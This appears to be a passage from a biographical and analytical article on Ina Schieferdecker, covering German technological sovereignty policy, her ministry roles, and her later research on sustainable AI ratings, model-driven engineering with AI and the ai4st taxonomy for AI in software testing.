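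On this definition, sovereignty and trade can support each other. Buyers who understand a product are harder to cheat, and firms that do their own research can make better use of what they import. Exports give a firm a larger market over which to spread its research costs. March and Schieferdecker report that early studies found much stronger evidence that technology helps trade than the reverse, though more recent work supports both effects. Many of these studies measured the productivity of firms, so applying their results to a country's sovereignty requires a further inference.

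If sovereignty depends on skills, a government has to build it mainly through research, education and innovation policy. Regulation is still necessary, but officials need technical knowledge to write good rules and check whether companies follow them. March and Schieferdecker want the state to support research well beyond the basic stage, buy new technology itself and promote common standards while research is still going on. Where a market tends towards a single winner, they think the state may have to fund a domestic alternative even though foreign suppliers already offer the product. They regard this as a permanent task, because new technologies keep appearing and often take years to find a use.

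### The example of chip-making machines

Their best example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a way of making advanced chips. An EUV machine uses light of a very short wavelength to draw structures less than 10 nanometres across on silicon. The German company Zeiss makes the extremely precise mirrors it needs, and another German company, Trumpf, supplies the laser for its very powerful light source. The Dutch company ASML builds the complete machines, which no other company in the world can do.

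In 2020 Europe was far from self-sufficient in chips. It had only about 10% of the world's chip manufacturing and relied heavily on suppliers in Asia and the United States. But the largest chip makers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, depended on European expertise. They all bought their lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company with more than 60% of that market.

This result took about thirty years. In 1989 thirteen countries set up JESSI, a joint research programme meant to recover ground Europe had lost in microchips. Successor programmes followed, and the first EUV projects ran from 2001 to 2005, each with ASML, Zeiss or both as partners. German governments invested nearly €100 million in the technology from 1998 onwards, or a little over €4 million a year. That is a small sum for such a result, although other governments, the EU and the companies also paid.

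The example supports the claim that a country can be strong in a technology without making the whole product. It is less convincing as a case of Europe deciding for itself. ASML bought Cymer, an American maker of light sources, in 2013, and the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, has not allowed ASML to sell its EUV machines to China. ASML's position also did not help European car makers when they ran short of ordinary chips in 2021. March and Schieferdecker chose two successes, EUV and Industrie 4.0, and examined no publicly funded technology that failed. Their cases show that patient funding can work, but not how often it does.

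### The free-trade objection

ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, worried instead that German politicians might interpret technological sovereignty defensively, as its paper *Europas Streben nach Technologiesouveränität* says some EU governments do. If they did, they would risk favouring protectionist interest groups and losing part of what Europe gains from trade and foreign investment. Germany would also become less attractive to investors and do less high-value manufacturing.

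March and Schieferdecker would agree with much of this, since they reject autarky and want sovereignty through international cooperation. The objection doesn't refute their definition, but it is a bigger problem for their policy. They count the ability to produce among the skills a country needs, and they allow the state to fund domestic versions of products already on the market. Almost any industry that wants a subsidy could claim that the country would otherwise lose an important ability. Their list of key technologies does little to limit such claims, because it adds data and quantum technologies to the European Commission's already broad list.

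The line between ability and production is also less clear in practice than in theory, because engineers learn a great deal by making things, and a country that stops making a product may forget how. A government therefore needs some way to decide which abilities are worth the cost of keeping production at home, and March and Schieferdecker don't offer one. BMBF's *Technological Sovereignty* is close to their paper on standards and democratic values, but it does offer a loose test, calling for domestic production only where the state needs it to remain able to act or to avoid one-sided dependence.

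More recent definitions differ mainly in how much they demand. The Rat für technologische Souveränität, an expert council, defines technological sovereignty in *Technologische Souveränität strategisch sichern* (2025) as the ability to guarantee access to key technologies at any time. This standard is harder to meet, because a country may understand a chip perfectly and still lose access to it when a foreign government stops the export. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, are closer to March and Schieferdecker. They want Europe to be able to make meaningful choices about technology without being locked into dependencies, and they also reject isolation.

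The policy of technological sovereignty has outlasted Schieferdecker's time in office. *Schlüsseltechnologien und technologische Souveränität* (2026), a chapter of the government's regular research report, the Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation, describes it as one of the government's central priorities. Three of the six fields in which the government now wants Germany to lead belonged to her directorate: AI, quantum technologies and microelectronics.

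### Supervisory roles

As Director-General, Schieferdecker also helped to oversee several research bodies. Her CV gives these dates:

| Body | Her role | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), a university and national research centre in one | Member of the supervisory board | November 2019 – November 2023 |
| CISPA, the Helmholtz centre for information security | Chair of the supervisory board | December 2019 – November 2023 |
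| German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) | Member of the supervisory board | March 2020 – June 2023 |
| SPRIND | Representative of the federal administration | June 2020 – June 2023 |

From February 2020 to June 2023 she also co-chaired the research field "Information" in the Helmholtz Association, a group of large national research centres that includes CISPA and KIT.

Only the SPRIND role was clearly a government seat, because she held it as a representative of the federal administration. The CV does not show whether the ministry had a right to fill the others, but the dates are a hint. Her roles at DFKI and SPRIND ended in the same month as her ministry post, while those at CISPA and KIT continued until November. At those two she may have been serving fixed terms of about four years that did not depend on her job. Either way, her directorate was a natural source of board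 members, as the 2020 chart lists both KIT and SPRIND under its divisions.

### Departure

Karliczek left office after the 2021 election, and Bettina Stark-Watzinger became minister on 8 December, according to BMBF's *Bettina Stark-Watzinger wants to move quickly on project launch* (2021). Schieferdecker stayed on under the new minister, who came from a different party, and says her own term ended in June 2023.

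That date comes from her CV, and no official announcement confirms it. The 2022 conference biography describes her as still in office, which counts against a departure in 2021. It isn't strong evidence, because it uses the directorate's old name and says she still holds the TU Berlin chair, so somebody probably copied it from an older version. Three other roles that ended in June 2023, according to the same CV, fit the date better.

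There is no public explanation of why she left. The directorate kept its name after the ministry's reorganisation in 2025, and Alexandra-Gwyn Paetz has headed it since August of that year, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Dr. Alexandra-Gwyn Paetz*.

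## Research on AI in testing and on sustainable AI since 2023

In her CV, Schieferdecker describes herself as an independent researcher and honorary professor of software-based innovation at TU Berlin. She has held the honorary professorship since February 2021, which overlapped with her time at the ministry. In Germany, an honorary professor teaches at a university without holding a chair there. The CV lists no new chair or institute post after June 2023.

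She still holds several older positions. She has sat on the information technology steering committee of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, since 2009. In October 2020 she joined the scientific committee of the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where young researchers meet prizewinning mathematicians and computer scientists, and became an honorary member of the German Testing Board. The CV is undated and leaves out at least one later role, her seat on the executive board of the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik). The presidium elected her in early 2026 by 25 votes to none, with two abstentions, according to the society's minutes. A policy brief the society published in July 2026 still lists her as a board member.

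She had no co-authors on the papers that dblp lists for her in 2024 and 2025, but she wrote most of her earlier ones with colleagues at FOKUS. That may explain why the recent papers are mainly surveys, classifications and proposals, since experiments on industrial software usually need a team.

### A star rating for sustainable AI

*Is Your AI-Based System Five Star Sustainable?* (Schieferdecker, 2024) begins by noting that some people debate the dangers of AI and consider a moratorium on its development and use necessary, while others want to use it against problems such as climate change. The abstract doesn't argue for or against a moratorium.

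The paper is about what she calls sustainable intelligence, which combines two ideas. "AI for sustainability" means using AI to reduce environmental damage, for instance by forecasting the next day's wind power. "Sustainable AI" means limiting the damage that AI itself does, above all through its electricity use. According to the abstract, she reviews ways of measuring and reducing that damage and proposes a "Rising Star system". Developers would use it to share their environmental and societal goals and to report their results, both qualitative and quantitative, in an open and standardised way.

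The title echoes Tim Berners-Lee's "Is your linked open data 5 star?", which she cites. A publisher earns the first star by putting data online under an open licence, and the other four by using a machine-readable format, a non-proprietary format, standard web identifiers and links to other data. Each star builds on the one before, so a city office can start with a scanned table and improve it later. Sustainability is harder to arrange in steps, because a developer can cut a system's energy use and make its decisions less fair in the same update.

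An invented example shows what the measured part of such a report could contain. A city uses a program that finds damage to roads in photographs. Training it took 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Each photograph needs half a watt-hour, and the city processes ten million a year, which adds 5,000 kilowatt-hours annually. If the power supply emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the emissions are

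- training: 2,000 × 0.4 = 800 kilograms, once
- use: 5,000 × 0.4 = 2,000 kilograms, every year.

After about five months, use has caused more emissions than training, so a report covering only training would leave out most of the total. Moving the program to a data centre whose power emits 0.1 kilograms would cut both figures by three quarters without changing the software.

These figures still leave out the manufacture of the computers and the water that cools them. They also don't show whether the program does any good, for example by letting the city repair roads earlier with less asphalt. Ratings of individual systems also don't account for how many systems are used. If efficient systems are cheap, people may use so many of them that total consumption rises, a problem the WBGU had identified for digital technology in general.

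Schieferdecker's proposal also had competitors. She cites SECure, a social and environmental certificate for AI systems that researchers suggested in 2020, and P7100, an IEEE project for a standard on measuring AI's environmental impact. A rating helps buyers only if many developers use the same one, so agreeing on a scheme may matter more than which one they choose.

### Models for AI-written code

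Her main paper on AI and software engineering appeared in September 2024 as "Next-Gen Software Engineering: AI-Assisted Big Models". She revised it in February and July 2025, and the July version is titled *Augmenting software engineering with AI and developing it further* (Schieferdecker, 2024). Another version has the shorter title *Augmenting software engineering with AI* (2024).

Schieferdecker starts from model-driven software engineering, in which designers first build a model of a program and tools then generate part of the code from it. It works for complex systems, but few companies have adopted it. Models take effort to build and maintain, and developers need special skills. When programmers change the generated code by hand, it no longer matches the model. Schieferdecker looked for modelling files on the code-sharing platform GitHub and found few. Most described data and interfaces,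 and very few described how a program should behave. She calls the count crude because file extensions don't reliably show what a file contains and the count leaves out diagrams saved as images.

AI tools, by contrast, have been able to learn from enormous amounts of open-source code, which she calls "big code". She proposes a counterpart called "big models", which would be large collections of models, some drawn by people and others extracted from existing programs. AI trained on these collections could help engineers write and update models, and the models would in turn serve as "guardrails" when AI writes code.

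For example, a model of a network connection might allow the command "close" only once the connection is established, while code written by an AI tool also accepts "close" when the program is still waiting for an answer. The code runs without crashing, and a reviewer could easily miss the mistake, but a tool that compares the code with the model can find it.

That check requires a model made independently of the code. Schieferdecker sees AI's ability to regenerate models from code as an answer to the old problem of keeping them up to date. But a model extracted from the faulty code would allow "close" in the same wrong place, so comparing the two would not reveal the fault. She mentions a different disadvantage, that an extracted model may not have the form or level of detail engineers need. Her proposal therefore works better for helping people understand a program than for checking it,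 unless engineers keep control of some of the models.

She wants them to do so through "pair modelling", which she adapts from pair programming. One partner, the driver, builds the model while the other, the navigator, reviews it and thinks about the design as a whole. A person and an AI agent can take either role and swap as they work.

*Augmenting software engineering with AI* draws its evidence from other people's research. Schieferdecker found 229 studies, 59 of them on AI in model-driven engineering, and classified 16 of these 59. In one, from 2023, Chen and colleagues had language models produce models of various subject areas. The results were fairly precise for classes and their attributes but missed many of the relationships between them. The researchers judged full automation impractical at the time. In another, from 2024, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents the roles of requirements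 engineer, developer and tester. The agents did best when they followed Scrum, a common way of organising software teams, and testing proved critical to the quality of the code.

The second result, which she lists under model-driven engineering, offers little support for her argument, because Scrum is a process model, a way of dividing up work, and her proposal concerns models of the software. None of the findings she describes shows how many more faults teams catch in AI-written code when they also have a design model. The paper on AI also cites her 14-page chapter "The Power of Models for Software Engineering", published in 2025.

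### The ai4st scheme

Schieferdecker's 2019 and 2020 texts on trustworthy AI were about testing AI systems. In 2025 she turned to the use of AI to test software of any kind. *Navigating the growing field of research on AI for software testing* (Schieferdecker, 2025) presents ai4st, a scheme for classifying research on this use of AI. The scheme would cover a study of an AI tool that writes tests for a payroll program, for example, but not a study of how to test a car's image-recognition system.

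Each paper gets an entry in five dimensions. Schieferdecker illustrates them with one sample paper:

| Dimension | Possible entries | Sample paper |
|---|---|---|
| Research topic | A general field of computer science | Testing and debugging |
| Purpose | Understand, generate or improve | Understand and improve |
| Testing target | A testing technique, activity or process | Testing activities |
| Type of AI | Symbolic, subsymbolic, generative, agentic or general | Deep learning, a subsymbolic type |
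| Level of automation | None, options, selection, partial or full | Selection |

Symbolic AI follows explicit rules, while subsymbolic AI includes statistics and neural networks. Generative AI produces text or code, and agentic AI plans and carries out several steps. Schieferdecker considered that general AI did not yet exist, so that category is empty.

The levels of automation are modeled on those for self-driving cars. At the level of *options*, a tool recommends tests and the tester chooses and adapts them. With *selection*, the AI picks from options people have defined in advance, such as which existing tests to run after a change. Under *partial automation*, it makes such choices by itself in simple, standard cases, and under *full automation*, it works without the developer. Each paper's entry gives the highest level its method reaches.

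The scheme exists as a taxonomy, a set of categories that people can apply by hand, and as an ontology, which also defines the relations between the categories in a language that computers can process. Researchers can query the ontology like a database, for example to find every paper that uses agentic AI.

This ontology has four layers. The lowest, gUFO, is a general vocabulary that separates lasting things, such as a research paper, from their qualities. Above it are stc, which covers more than 200 software-testing terms and 20 kinds of relation between them, and ai4se, Schieferdecker's earlier scheme for AI in software engineering as a whole. The top layer is ai4st. For stc she relied mainly on the glossary of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, so that researchers and working testers would use the same words. Existing ontologies didn't meet her needs because some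 covered only tests that run the program and left out code analysis, and others had no link to the profession's standard vocabulary.

The five dimensions do not cover how well a method works, so a tool that finds most of the faults in a program can have the same entries as one that finds almost none. In the paper on ai4se, Schieferdecker acknowledges that some rival taxonomies treat the human side of using AI in more detail, and she plans to extend hers.

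### The literature survey

To try the scheme out, Schieferdecker needed papers to classify. She started with the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Ottawa and the meetings held alongside it, followed up the works cited there, and added papers from two digital libraries for 2020 to 2025. She then narrowed the collection in stages:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers found | 1,643 |
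| At least two testing terms in the title or abstract | 949 |
| At least one AI term as well | 656 |
| Relevant original research | 38 |

She required two testing terms because a paper with only one probably mentions testing in passing. In the last step, she read the papers that the keywords had selected and rejected 94% of them. Her rules excluded surveys, comparisons, posters and research on testing AI.

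Sixteen of the 38 titles mention language models, ChatGPT or generative AI. Many of the studies are about writing tests, whether from design diagrams, for web interfaces or for the screens that users see. Others are about choosing which tests to run first, looking for security holes or summarising tests for human readers.

A few papers address the oracle problem. AsserT5, for example, is a language model trained to write assertions, the statements in a test that specify what the program should return. If a shop's program wrongly takes 15% off instead of 10%, an AI that derives the assertion from the program's code may write that a €100 order should cost €85, and the test will then pass only if the price is wrong. The AI needs another source for the right answer, such as the written requirements.

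Schieferdecker selected papers by keyword, so she would have missed any that used only terms absent from the ontology. Authors often used variants of the standard terms, such as "unit test" where the ontology had "unit-level test". She allowed for many of these, but the analysis still found 40 candidates for new terms, 53 for synonyms and 26 that could be either. The first version of stc even lacked "fuzz testing", a subject on which she had published.

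She also classified the papers alone. In many systematic reviews, two people sort the same papers independently and report how often they agree, which shows how clear the categories are. Some of her decisions look debatable. Her rules exclude evaluations, yet the 38 papers include "On the Effectiveness of LLMs for Manual Test Verifications". Her additions to the ontology list "penetration testing" both as a term found in the testing board's glossary and as one missing from it. She put the data and the ontologies online, so others can correct such slips.

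The emphasis on ICSE 2025 affected the search more than the final list, since the bibliography places only a handful of the 38 papers at that conference or its side meetings. Schieferdecker was close to this research community, having co-edited the proceedings of one of those meetings, on test automation. None of the 38 papers used evolutionary algorithms, which improve tests by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. She concluded that these algorithms were not currently in focus, but their absence may be due to the sample, since researchers had worked on them for years, and she and Stefan Wappler had published on the method in 2007.

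She called the survey an initial one and meant it mainly to show that the categories worked. The 38 papers were enough for that, because they covered all the purposes and levels of automation and 28 different testing targets, but they were too few to show how common each kind of research is.

### How far automation has moved

In mid-2025 Schieferdecker wrote that selection was the most common level of automation in ai4se. According to the paper on that scheme, options and selection are together the most common, partial automation is increasing, and full automation is "rather unrealistic" for complex industrial software. The paper's table of 17 general studies doesn't quite fit this description, since nine reach partial automation, seven reach selection and one offers options. She may have had everyday practice in mind, or a larger set of papers.

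The finding is now out of date. In the German Informatics Society's policy brief *KI-basiertes Software-Engineering als Schlüsseltechnologie digitaler Souveränität* (Becker, Bodden and colleagues, 2026), Schieferdecker and eleven co-authors describe coding agents that create whole features, tests and bug fixes across several files and then test the results repeatedly. They warn of security holes and hard-to-maintain code, though the study they cite for these problems dates from 2025 and so describes older tools. They want qualified developers to review the code and experts to make the final decisions, especially where safety is at stake.

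AI has also moved beyond testing into formal proof, the subject of Schieferdecker's doctorate. In "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale" (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. The work was part of a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. Earlier, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years. While a test tries one input at a time, the proofs for one library, used with RISC-V computer chips, cover every input up to a set size and show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error. This work ranks well above selection on Schieferdecker's scale.

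*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) argues that agents can shift testers' work from designing tests to supervising the agents that design them, and that testers may then rely on the agents too much. A tester who approves 500 generated tests without working out what any of them should show adds little to the agent's judgement. Machine-checked proofs remove part of the burden of checking, since the checking program rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, but somebody still has to make sure that the proved property is the one users need.
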